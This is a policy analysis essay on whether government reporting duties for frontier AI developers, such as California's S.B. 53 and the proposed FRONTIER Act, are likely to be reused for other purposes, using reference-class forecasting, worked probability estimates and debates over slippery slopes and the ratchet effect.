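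The history of American census forms gives some reason to doubt that reports about companies are safer from reuse than files on individuals. Companies fill in these forms for statistical purposes, and the law has long required the Census Bureau to keep the answers confidential. Around 1960, while investigating acquisitions by the paper manufacturer St. Regis, the Federal Trade Commission demanded the company's own copies of its census reports. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the company had to hand them over, because the confidentiality rule bound the Census Bureau and did not protect copies in the company's files. Congress extended the protection to those copies in 1962.

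A coder would record this as an expansion of purpose, from statistics to antitrust enforcement, that was later reversed. The case is known because it reached the Supreme Court, so it can't be used to estimate how often such expansions happen. It does show that officials don't always leave business data alone, and it reveals a weak point that drafters of a compute reporting law could easily miss. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and outside bodies to keep unredacted assessment reports for at least five years. The bill's exemption from freedom of information requests would not prevent another agency from demanding those copies.

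### Comparing the classes

| Class | Who the reports are about | Number of reporters | How sensitive the data are | Value to other agencies | Legal limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports under the FRONTIER Act | AI companies | Possibly a handful | Trade secrets and security weaknesses | Probably high for defence, trade and competition officials | Limits on access, no list of permitted uses |
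| Databases on individuals | People | Varies widely | Often high, as with DNA or health data | High for police | From strict bans to "any lawful purpose" |
| Bank transaction reports | Bank customers | Thousands of firms | High | High for police and tax officials | Broad purposes in the founding law |
| Chemical and nuclear declarations | Companies and states | Thousands of chemical plants, most of the world's governments | Trade secrets and security information | Probably high for intelligence and trade officials | Strict for the international bodies, variable for governments |
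| Safety reports | Companies and their staff | From a few firms to whole industries | Mistakes and possible legal liability | High for prosecutors and for people who sue | Strict in aviation, weaker in many other industries |

None of the four classes matches the FRONTIER Act in every column. The Act is closest to chemical declarations and safety reports in who reports and what the reports contain. But its limits on reuse are looser than those of the chemical treaty or NASA's system, which makes them closer to the limits on bank reports.

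Choosing the class with the most matching columns would be a mistake if some of the features have no effect on expansion. For example, it would be irrelevant that two databases were both in blue buildings. The features in the table are more plausible, but the evidence that they affect expansion is uneven.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for legal limits and usefulness to other agencies, but it is still thin. Either could explain why Australian police are known to have obtained check-in records but not data from the national contact tracing app. The Danish burglary research suggests that usefulness matters even where the law is restrictive.

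The value of compute reports to other agencies is harder to judge. A burglary detective would have no use for them, but officials concerned with trade and defence might. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS doesn't suggest that the government used any company's safety reports to do this, but the directive shows that officials outside the safety agencies may want to know in detail what a model can do.

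There is also some evidence about where data are stored, which the table leaves out. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no misuse of contact tracing apps that kept records on people's own phones. Compute reports can't have this protection, because their purpose is to give a government the information.

We can only guess whether it matters that the reports concern companies rather than people. Companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and will notice if a report they filed in confidence turns up in a tax audit. But the US Privacy Act doesn't protect them, and voters may care less about a company's secrets than about their own. St. Regis lost despite having good lawyers, though Congress then changed the law.

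The small number of reporting companies could also make the data either less or more open to other uses. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Phone records were attractive because they could be used to search a whole population, and a handful of company files can't be used that way. But data from so few companies is also hard to keep anonymous. The bill would have the Under Secretary send Congress an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. If only five companies file, a well-informed reader may be able to guess which one had the accident.

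Sensitivity may make officials less willing to share data, or it may make the data more valuable. DNA and health records are both sensitive, but their histories in the counts so far are very different.

Researchers could test some of these guesses with a list of past reporting duties on companies, such as the one kept under the US Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. Federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more people or companies for the same information, and they have to renew that approval at least every three years. For each request, they explain who will use the information, for what purpose, and what confidentiality they have promised. A researcher could take a random sample of the duties on companies that began in the 1990s and compare the explanations from one renewal to the next. The list would miss undisclosed uses, but it would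 include hundreds of routine reporting duties that nobody has written about.

### More companies or a new purpose?

The databases on individuals grew mainly in coverage, and a fixed reporting threshold can also widen coverage without any change in the law. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s. As prices rose, ordinary transactions began to exceed it, so coverage grew even though the purpose of the reports didn't change.

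Something similar happens with training compute as chips become cheaper. Suppose a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs $80 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. In four years the same run will cost $20 million, so companies with a quarter of the budget will be able to afford it.

The FRONTIER Act would partly counteract this. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Lowering the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would therefore take a new act of Congress. The spending requirements would also keep smaller companies out of the more demanding tiers, however cheap training became. The EU's threshold is less stable, since the Commission can amend it to reflect technical progress without a full new law.

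The bill's definition of a frontier model could still cover far more than a handful of companies. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. On one reading, a small company that fine-tuned a freely available model above the threshold would have a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning took one afternoon. It would have only the basic duties, but there could be thousands of such companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related complaint about a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that the plan's fixed costs don't work for "the long tail of small custom models".

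Changes made before a bill passes won't appear in the count. If Congress adds Subramanyam's language on containment to the FRONTIER Act before passing it, containment will be part of the founding purpose. If Congress adds the same language two years later, a coder will have to decide whether containment is a new purpose, even though developers would end up with the same duties.

### Cloud customers and chips

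Before California passed S.B. 53, its legislators considered a broader bill, S.B. 1047, which would have put duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS notes that S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, and that it is generally the more modest bills that have become law. Proposals have so far tended to narrow before enactment, though the FRONTIER Act has brought back some heavier measures.

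A duty on cloud companies, such as the one in the draft rule of January 2024, would differ from a duty on developers because cloud companies would be reporting on their customers, who might never learn of the reports. Cloud companies would also have to examine many customers to find the few who were training large models. Bank reporting works the same way, and the draft rule's identity checks were similar to those that banks carry out on new customers.

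Proposals to monitor the chips themselves go further. A chip that reports its location or logs the work it does collects information continuously from every owner, including those who never train a large model. The closest past systems may be those that track phones or vehicles. None of the reporting duties described here requires such chips.

If a government first collected reports from developers and later added reports from cloud companies to catch developers who had not filed, the coding form would record new data and new targets but the same purpose. People who use cloud services might reasonably see this as the most important change in the system's history. A forecast for a developer-only law should therefore include a separate probability that cloud reporting will follow. A proposal that includes cloud reporting from the start needs its own reference class, and bank reports are the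 obvious place to start.

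## How could a forecast for compute reporting be built?

A forecaster needs a named law, a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. Without these, no one could score a forecast of whether compute reporting will expand beyond its original purpose. Two people who disagree about it today could still disagree in 2036, even if they had all the facts.

California's S.B. 53 is a convenient choice because it is in force and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, it states what its incident reports are for. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond" if AI models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. The question could then read:

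> Between 1 January 2026 and 31 December 2035, will anyone use a report that a developer filed under S.B. 53 for a purpose outside the law's text as signed on 29 September 2025?

The founding purpose of the reporting is to learn of catastrophic risks from the largest models, respond to them and enforce the law's own duties. The purpose has expanded if a tax office uses a report to assess a developer, or a competition authority uses one in a merger case. Passing an incident report to another agency doesn't count by itself, because the law already allows that, but the receiving agency's use of the report could count.

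That permission doesn't mention the regular summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Officials must restrict these to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary turned up in another department, a coder would record a new user and check carefully for a new purpose.

The question also needs rules of evidence. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a question about training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ranks its sources in advance, with developers' statements first, then outside estimates, then expert advice. For S.B. 53, the ranking could start with court rulings and official audits, followed by news reports that quote documents. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a panel that decides the answer when a question can't be resolved without judgement. The panel should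 wait until the end of 2037 for late evidence. Even that wait may be too short, since the bulk collection of American phone records stayed secret for seven years.

### Coverage, abolition and secret use

Other changes need questions of their own, all for the same ten years.

| Question | What counts as yes | Can public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the law cover more? | The legislature lowers the compute threshold or adds new kinds of firm, such as cloud companies | Yes |
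| Will more developers have to report under the present threshold? | At least 20 developers fall under the law at the end of 2035 | Partly, because developers don't always publish their training compute |
| Will the duty end? | Repeal, a court ruling or federal law permanently ends the duty to report to California | Yes |
| Will officials secretly use the reports for something else? | They do so, and nobody outside finds out | Never |

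As a starting point for the second question, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reports that in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the law's definition, and only OpenAI was known to be large enough for the heavier duties. The number of covered developers is likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90 percent confidence, between 45 and 148 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2028. That forecast is for models rather than developers, and one company may train a dozen of them.

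The legislature could also stop this growth by updating the law's definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them so that they still pick out frontier models. If the law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest at the time of their release, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies that it would cover about 15 a year, with no clear upward trend.

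Abolition is hard to define in this case. S.B. 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to override state AI laws for three years. A duty that Congress suspends until 2030 has not ended permanently, so it would count as a no in the table. California may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule that doesn't require them to report to the state. S.B. 53 would then remain in force, but the state would stop receiving reports. A forecaster should decide in advance how to treat that case. It would be reasonable to count it as an end to reporting, since there would be no new reports to misuse.

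Nobody can confirm secret use while it stays secret, and a lack of evidence doesn't rule it out. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions like this, in which forecasters are scored on how well they predict one another's forecasts. In a test on questions with known answers, these forecasters were as accurate as forecasters scored on the real outcomes. The method could give a useful estimate of secret use, but if all the forecasters have read the same fifty articles about function creep, they may predict one another very well and still be wrong.

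### What forecasters have already published

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of whether officials will use compute reports for a new purpose. The closest forecasts are about whether reporting rules will exist, or whether governments will later restrict computing power.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2023) asked whether the federal reporting duty would still be in place at the end of 2025. In November 2025, its 43 forecasters put the chance at 3 percent. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), a version that opened and closed on a single day that month, drew 106 forecasters, and the average, with bots included, was 15 percent. Trump had revoked the underlying order in January, so it is hard to see what justified the higher figure.

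According to a copy of the question on a play-money market, *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a rule counted only if it required developers to report the same information as Biden's order did. This criterion is precise, but a rule that dropped only the test results would have counted as the end of reporting.

*Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?*, a question haukurth posted on the same site as the original, covers something closer to what critics fear. The forecast was 42 percent in October 2024. It can't substitute for a forecast of expansion, because Congress could restrict computing power without using a developer's report.

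### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. For compute reporting, the first kind includes the wording of S.B. 53. They argued that people rely mainly on the first kind, even when it is scanty, and neglect the second.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked their curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known this history all along but hadn't thought to use it.

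Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, with good reason. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast and attracted about half the expected passengers.

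Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, which starts from a base rate and then adjusts it. Since then, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) has reported on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a probability and what happened, by 6 to 11 percent. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* explains that probability training encouraged people to use reference classes and to average several estimates. Those were only parts of the training, so the improvement can't be credited to base rates alone. Four years of tournaments also couldn't test a ten-year forecast. Still, the procedure has better support than the main alternative,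 reading the law and guessing.

### A worked calculation

Every number in this calculation is illustrative because nobody has measured the actual rates. Each class rate is the share of systems in that class that publicly and provably expanded their purpose within ten years, before anyone abolished them.

Suppose the closest class is safety reporting by companies, and a researcher has followed six such systems for ten years without seeing any of them expand its purpose. The observed rate is zero, but that isn't a sensible forecast, because seeing no expansions in six systems is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 percent.

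Statisticians deal with this by adding a *prior*, a statement of what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. Let the prior be worth four imaginary systems, one of which expanded. The estimate is then

(0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 4) = 10 percent.

The prior affects the forecast a good deal when there are only six systems, but very little when there are many. If the researcher had followed 60 systems and none had expanded its purpose, the same prior would give a forecast of 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent.

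Now suppose that 25 percent of financial reporting systems and 40 percent of databases on individuals expanded. A forecaster who thinks compute reporting is most like bank reporting might give the financial class a weight of 0.5, company safety reports 0.3 and databases on individuals 0.2:

0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 23.5 percent.

A critic who sees compute reporting mainly as surveillance might give databases on individuals 0.5, financial reports 0.3 and safety reports 0.2:

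0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 29.5 percent.

The two forecasters disagree about how to classify compute reporting, yet their forecasts differ by only six points. Neither should report decimal places. The weights are also judgements that don't follow from the data. A law that belongs to several classes could have an expansion rate higher or lower than any of theirs, so the average hedges between analogies.

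### Which input matters most?

The rates of 25 and 40 percent may come from a record that over-represents expansions. A forecaster can correct them by converting each rate to odds and dividing by how many times more likely writers were to record an expansion than a system that stayed narrow. If they were three times as likely, 25 percent becomes 10 percent and 40 percent becomes 18 percent. The six safety systems need no such correction, because the researcher followed all of them.

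| Assumption | First set of weights | Critic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Class rates taken at face value | 23.5 percent | 29.5 percent |
| Prior worth one expansion in two systems instead of four | 24 percent | 30 percent |
| Narrow systems twice as likely to be recorded | 34 percent | 43 percent |
| Expansions 3 times as likely to be recorded | 12 percent | 14 percent |
| Expansions 12 times as likely to be recorded | 5 percent | 5 percent |

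The forecast depends far more on the recording ratio than on the prior or the weights. Changing the prior shifts it by less than a point, and changing the weights never shifts it by more than nine. Moving from the third row to the last shifts it by 29 points under the first set of weights and 37 under the critic's. At a ratio of 12, the choice of weights hardly matters, because both sets give a forecast of about 5 percent. Finding out what happened to some systems that nobody wrote about would therefore be more useful than arguing about whether AI companies are more like banks or airlines.

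Hidden expansions, by contrast, would raise the forecast. Suppose the class rates come from complete registers, but the coders found only half of the real expansions. The true rates for the two larger classes would then be 50 and 80 percent. Finding no expansions among the six safety systems would also be weaker evidence that such systems rarely expand, so the estimate for that class would be about 15 percent instead of 10 with the same prior. The forecast would rise to 46 percent under the first set of weights and 58 percent under the critic's.

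These higher figures estimate the chance that someone uses the reports for a new purpose, whether or not the public ever learns of it. The question about S.B. 53 requires public proof, so a forecaster should answer it with the rate of proven expansions and leave out the hidden ones, provided that future investigators look about as hard as past ones did. On the same evidence, a forecaster could give 24 percent for a publicly proven expansion, which a panel can judge, and 46 percent for any expansion, proven or not.

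### Adjusting for the law itself

A forecaster will also have an estimate for the particular law. Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving such an estimate towards the class average, and further when the outcome is less predictable.

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, a rough measure of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is the average plus 60 percent of the gap between the two figures, or 8,800 copies.

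The same approach works as a rule of thumb for probabilities. Suppose an expert who has read S.B. 53 closely puts the chance of expansion at 60 percent. Given pairs of old reporting laws, only one of which expanded, the expert could pick the one that did 65 percent of the time. Predictability is then 0.3, and the forecast becomes 23.5 + 0.3 × (60 − 23.5), or about 34 percent. An equally accurate expert who started at 10 percent would end at about 19 percent, so the gap between them would shrink from 50 points to 15.

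Some facts about a law, such as the threat of federal preemption, deserve more weight than a general impression. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* recounts that a December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and that a task force began this work the next month. If a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that the federal government ends California's reporting before anyone has had much time to misuse the reports, in addition to the ordinary risk of repeal, the forecast falls from 23.5 to about 14 percent, mostly for reasons unrelated to how well California protects the data.

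### Is AI too new for a reference class?

Both critics and supporters of compute reporting can object that no past system resembles it. AI is advancing unusually fast, a few companies control it, and the reports may describe dangers that no government has dealt with.

Flyvbjerg and others who study large projects often hear this objection. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls it uniqueness bias and reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that projects can be physically unique and still statistically similar. For example, most railways go over budget even though each crosses different ground.

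This is a good reply for railways, where decades of data show the similarity, but nobody has shown it for reporting laws. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss outcomes beyond those in the historical record.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the quantity being forecast. For example, the costs of developing two unrelated products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easier to compare. Although the technology here is new, governments have long had officials, courts and legislatures, and have long kept files. A forecast could therefore start with how often officials find another use for files they already hold. If AI makes the reports much more valuable than earlier files, that is a reason to adjust this base rate upwards, and the forecaster should say by how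 much.

### Can lawmakers design against expansion?

The second objection is that a base rate treats what happens to a law as a matter of chance, when its drafters can choose its terms. They can list the permitted uses, make other uses a crime, or require the data to be destroyed after a year.

Some legal safeguards against expansion probably work. Australia's strict protection for its contact tracing app is one likely reason police are known to have used check-in records but not the app. Other safeguards have been less effective. Denmark's parliament limited its DNA database to a list of crimes, but police on Bornholm found a way around the list within months. The reference class rates already reflect whatever protection past laws gave, so a forecaster who lowers the estimate because S.B. 53 limits access may be counting an ordinary safeguard twice.

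An adjustment makes sense when a law has a protection that most laws in its class lacked. If there were reason to think that a closed list of uses halves the odds of expansion, the estimate would fall from 23.5 percent to 13 percent. It would be better to calculate the rate separately for past laws with such a list, if there are enough of them. Drafters can't judge the effect well by intuition. Like the curriculum team estimating its schedule, they know their plan in detail but can't foresee all the ways it might fail.

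### Early signs

A forecast made in 2026 shouldn't stand untouched until 2035. Several developments would be good reasons to revise it.

- **New readers.** An agency with no role in AI safety gains routine access, or officials pass on the internal-risk summaries that the law's sharing clause leaves out.
- **Weaker limits.** The legislature repeals the need-to-know rule, or a court decides that it doesn't cover copies in a developer's own files.
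- **New data links.** A department pays for software that connects the reports to tax, procurement or export records.
- **A new argument for the data.** LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, and that officials could use it in national security assessments. Neither use requires the reports, but both would give people a reason to ask for them.
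- **A serious incident.** Representative Subramanyam's push to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, as Kelley reported. Incidents like this may lead to wider coverage more often than to new purposes, so they should mainly move the coverage forecast.

How far a sign should move the forecast depends on how much more common it is in systems that expand than in those that don't. Suppose other agencies gained access in 60 percent of the past systems that went on to expand, and in 15 percent of those that never did. The sign is four times as common in the first group, so the forecaster multiplies the odds by four, which raises a forecast of 23.5 percent to 55 percent. If the sign were equally common in both groups, it shouldn't change the forecast. These shares have to come from a register too, because a list of known expansions gives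 only the first.

Quiet years should lower the forecast as well. If the yearly risk is constant, and leaving abolition aside, a ten-year forecast of 23.5 percent falls to about 12.5 percent after five years in which nothing has happened, only because less time remains. Whether those quiet years are also evidence of a lower yearly risk depends on who has been looking for new uses. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the law doesn't require the summary to list who read the reports or why. Five years of summaries might therefore not mention a new use even if there had been one.

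## Would a lower rate answer the worry about function creep?

Suppose researchers built a register of past reporting laws and found that only one in ten expanded its purpose within ten years. Critics of compute reporting who argue that such expansion is common would have to drop that argument, but critics who never claimed this could accept the figure and still oppose the law.

Critics who rely on the argument from past creep reason that monitoring systems usually expand, so legislators should judge compute reporting by what it will probably become. If only one system in ten expands, that conclusion no longer follows, and these critics would have to give way. But a rate of 45 percent would also defeat their argument, and few legislators would ignore a 45 percent chance that officials will use a law for some other purpose. The mistake is to consider only what a law will *probably* become,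 which treats a 45 percent risk and a 1 percent risk alike.

### Rare expansions that do great harm

A more careful critic can replace "probably" with an estimate of expected harm:

1. If compute reporting expands, the harm could be grave or hard to undo.
2. The chance of such an expansion is small, but not negligible.
3. Legislators should weigh a possible harm by its size multiplied by its chance.
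4. So the expected harm may outweigh the benefits of reporting, even if expansion is unlikely.

If losses are measured on a common scale, a law with a 5 percent chance of an expansion that causes a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 5. A law with a 50 percent chance of an expansion that causes a loss of 5 has an expected loss of 2.5. The first law has twice the expected loss, even though it is one-tenth as likely to expand.

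Much of the harm from an expansion can come from how long it lasts. A misuse that does 5 units of harm a year does 100 units if it takes twenty years to end. British officials could at least destroy the DNA samples they should not have kept, but nobody can take back a description of an AI company's security weaknesses once a rival or a foreign intelligence service has read it.

A lower rate still weakens this argument proportionally. If the chance of the grave expansion were 1 percent instead of 5, the expected loss would be 1, and the other law would be worse. The critic therefore has to estimate the chance as well as the harm. *Fear and Liberty* (Sunstein, 2004) uses the term "probability neglect" for focusing on the worst case and disregarding its likelihood. It explains how public fear can produce unjustified intrusions on civil liberties, but people who fear the government can make the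 same mistake. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), which is broadly sympathetic to such fears, points out that creating a police department may lead to arming it, and eventually to a police state. This has happened in some places, and people accept police departments anyway.

### How one decision makes the next likelier

Volokh's own subject is a different argument, about causes:

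1. Passing a narrow law, A, would materially raise the chance that other people later bring about B.
2. B would be bad.
3. So even people who like A should count the added chance of B against it.

Drawing a clear line between A and B helps only if other voters, judges and legislators will draw it in the same place.

Volokh shows how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. A hypothetical town votes on street cameras whose tapes the police will record over every day. Twenty percent of voters oppose any cameras, another 20 percent want only this limited scheme, and 60 percent would prefer to add face recognition and a permanent archive. But 30 percent of each of the two groups that like cameras think they cost too much, so the limited scheme passes with 56 percent. A vote on the full scheme at the start would have failed with 42 percent. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the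 cost objection disappears, and the full scheme passes with 60 percent.

Volokh suggests checking a proposal for this risk by asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers it would give the government, and what else these would make cheaper. Reports under California's S.B. 53 mainly provide information. A tax office would save little by using them, because developers already file accounts. Export control officials might save a good deal, since they would otherwise have to find out for themselves what a company's model can do. A critic could look for evidence of this, other than a base rate, in what those officials now spend on similar information or in requests they have already made for it.

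A plausible mechanism may still be weak, or absent in a given case. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible. With a register, the police know which homes to search, and they may have legal grounds for a warrant. But registration might also make confiscation less likely, by prompting gun owners' groups to act. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh says no one can be sure that registration helped to cause it. He uses hypothetical cases throughout because it is generally so hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

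A base rate can't settle that question either, because it includes cases where the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose 30 percent of reporting laws expand, but in five-sixths of those cases officials would have obtained the same information another way. The laws then add only 5 percentage points to the chance of the harm. The base rate does set an upper limit on what a law can add, though. If 2 percent of comparable laws expand, passing one adds at most 2 points.

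That ceiling applies only to expansions of the system itself. If compute reporting accustomed legislators to regulating AI hardware, and they later passed a separate law to monitor chips, a register would still record the reporting law as having stayed narrow. A critic who worries about a new law like this needs evidence about how legislators come to pass one, and the rates for existing systems will help little.

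### Do emergency powers ratchet upward?

The expected-harm argument draws much of its strength from the idea that governments rarely give powers back. People often compare this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argues that the US federal government's authority jumped during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that it shrank after each crisis, but not to the level it would have reached without one.

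Higgs offers two causes. During a crisis, governments prefer commands such as conscription and price controls to taxes, because voters notice taxes more. Afterwards, people who have lived under the controls find them less alarming, and earlier warnings about them seem exaggerated. In 1917, for example, Congress passed a wartime law on trading with the enemy that gave the president power over gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks, the first step in taking the United States off the gold standard. Higgs suggests that the wartime restrictions had made influential people more willing to accept this. Roosevelt's use of the law would count as a new purpose under the coding scheme for surveillance systems.

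The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticise the related claim that each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before. They object that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but not fall, and they find it implausible that people would keep consenting to such changes. In their view, long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They also argue that the theory's supporters ignore trends in the other direction, such as the rise of individual rights.

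Higgs had proposed a mechanism sixteen years earlier, so the complaint that one is missing has less force against him. The point about long-term trends is harder for him to answer, because he accepts that government would have grown without any crisis. His case therefore depends on estimating how much it would have grown, which nobody can observe directly.

An exchange on the economics site Econlib (2014) shows how difficult the estimate is. The economist Bryan Caplan had abandoned Higgs's theory after another economist, Tyler Cowen, argued that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression, and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Caplan later found that the crisis had affected Sweden even though it didn't fight. Its government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the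 United States. Cowen replied that Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend, which counts against a ratchet. Caplan answered that the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s. One reader asked how anyone could know where the steeper trend line should start.

Cowen was right to look for a country without the supposed cause, but Sweden alone could not have settled the matter, even if it had clearly lacked that cause. Higgs joined the discussion to complain that it had little to do with his claim. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he insists that the scope and power of government matter as well as its spending, and that changes in scope and power don't leave the kind of numerical record economists are used to. That is a fair objection to judging his theory by budgets, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

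Neither side has counted a set of emergency powers chosen without regard to what later happened to them. Higgs studied one country and concentrated on three enormous crises. He also used a contrasting case, the depression of the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland's government stayed on the gold standard even though doing so badly hurt it politically, but one case is too few to give a rate. Posner and Vermeule relied mainly on general reasoning and on trends that they thought their opponents had overlooked.

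Vermeule later did case studies of three statutes, two American and one British, each passed within a year of a major terrorist attack, according to the abstract in *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*. This sample excludes any attack that led to no new law. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Studying how legislators wrote a law may answer that question, but it can't show what officials will do with the law afterwards. One of the three statutes was the Patriot Act of 2001, which the National Security Agency relied on for its secret collection of phone records.

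Givens (2013), in *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, used the same act to examine why anti-terrorism laws are hard to undo. He notes that the laws may work, and that a politician who repeals one risks being blamed for the next attack. He describes twelve years of failed attempts to cut the act back, during which Republican and Democratic administrations renewed the parts that were due to expire. But Congress passed a law in 2015 to end the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the section used to justify that collection lapse. A researcher who stopped collecting data in 2013 would have missed both changes and recorded only the power's growth.

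*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of American regulation during the pandemic, comes closer to an unselected count because its data cover regulatory restrictions in every state. But the data run only from 2018 to 2020, so they can't show which restrictions outlasted the emergency. They also concern regulation in general. A similar count for surveillance powers would have to follow each power for a decade or more.

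### Are the worst cases typical?

An estimate of expected harm based on published cases also depends on how those cases became known. Serious events get more coverage than trivial ones, as lists of killings in Iraq showed, and people remember them longer. If the same is true of function creep, the typical expansion is milder than the literature suggests.

Suppose 20 systems expanded. Two of the expansions caused a loss of 100 each and the other 18 a loss of 5 each, so the average loss was 14.5. If writers recorded both serious cases but only three of the mild ones, the average in the record would be 43, about three times too high. Overestimating the rate of expansion would compound the error. If the true rate is 10 percent, the expected loss from a new system is 1.45. A critic who believed the rate was 30 percent and the average loss was 43 would expect a loss of 12.9, nearly nine times as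 much.

Vermeule (2005), in *Libertarian Panics*, gives a psychological reason to expect such errors. He argues that the biases behind security panics can also convince the public that justified security measures are attacks on liberty. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* (2005), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the general bias with parents, who may worry more about school shootings than traffic even if a car is far more likely to hit their child on the way to school. With government power, a similarly vivid fear might come from the memory of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, this basic argument is plausible, but there is no evidence that exaggerated fear of government is a problem worth worrying about. Vermeule calls libertarian panics a regular occurrence in American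 history, but to support that he would need a list of security measures that included the ones people accepted calmly.

Critics can reply that the most serious expansions may be the best hidden. Officials have more reason to conceal a programme that covers a whole population than a minor file-sharing arrangement, and intelligence agencies are better at concealment than town councils. In the example above, one further undiscovered expansion with a loss of 500 would raise the true average from 14.5 to about 38. The biased record's figure of 43 would then happen to be nearly right.

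Missing cases are a bigger problem for estimating the average loss than for estimating a rate, because a rate can't exceed 100 percent, while a single hidden case could raise the average loss by any amount. Researchers can set an upper limit on the average only by assuming a largest possible loss, and they should state what it is.

The likely direction of the error also depends on how officials use the data. If a competition authority relied on a developer's safety report in a merger case, the developer would probably find out and object in court. An intelligence agency that studied the same report for weaknesses in the developer's security would not need to tell anyone. Published cases could therefore exaggerate the typical harm from enforcement while missing the worst harm from spying.

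### Harms that monitoring prevented

Supporters of monitoring have lists too. Givens reports that the foreign policy writer Max Boot credited the National Security Agency's surveillance with helping to reduce terrorism in the United States after 2001. In June 2013 the agency's director told Congress that its programmes had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. The following January, a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported on one of these, the phone records programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which that programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

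A list of successes raises the same questions as a list of abuses. Agencies have an interest in announcing a foiled plot, but not a year of searches that found nothing. They may also have to keep some successes secret. People will remember a foiled massacre longer than a foiled robbery. In either case, the police might have caught the plotters by other means.

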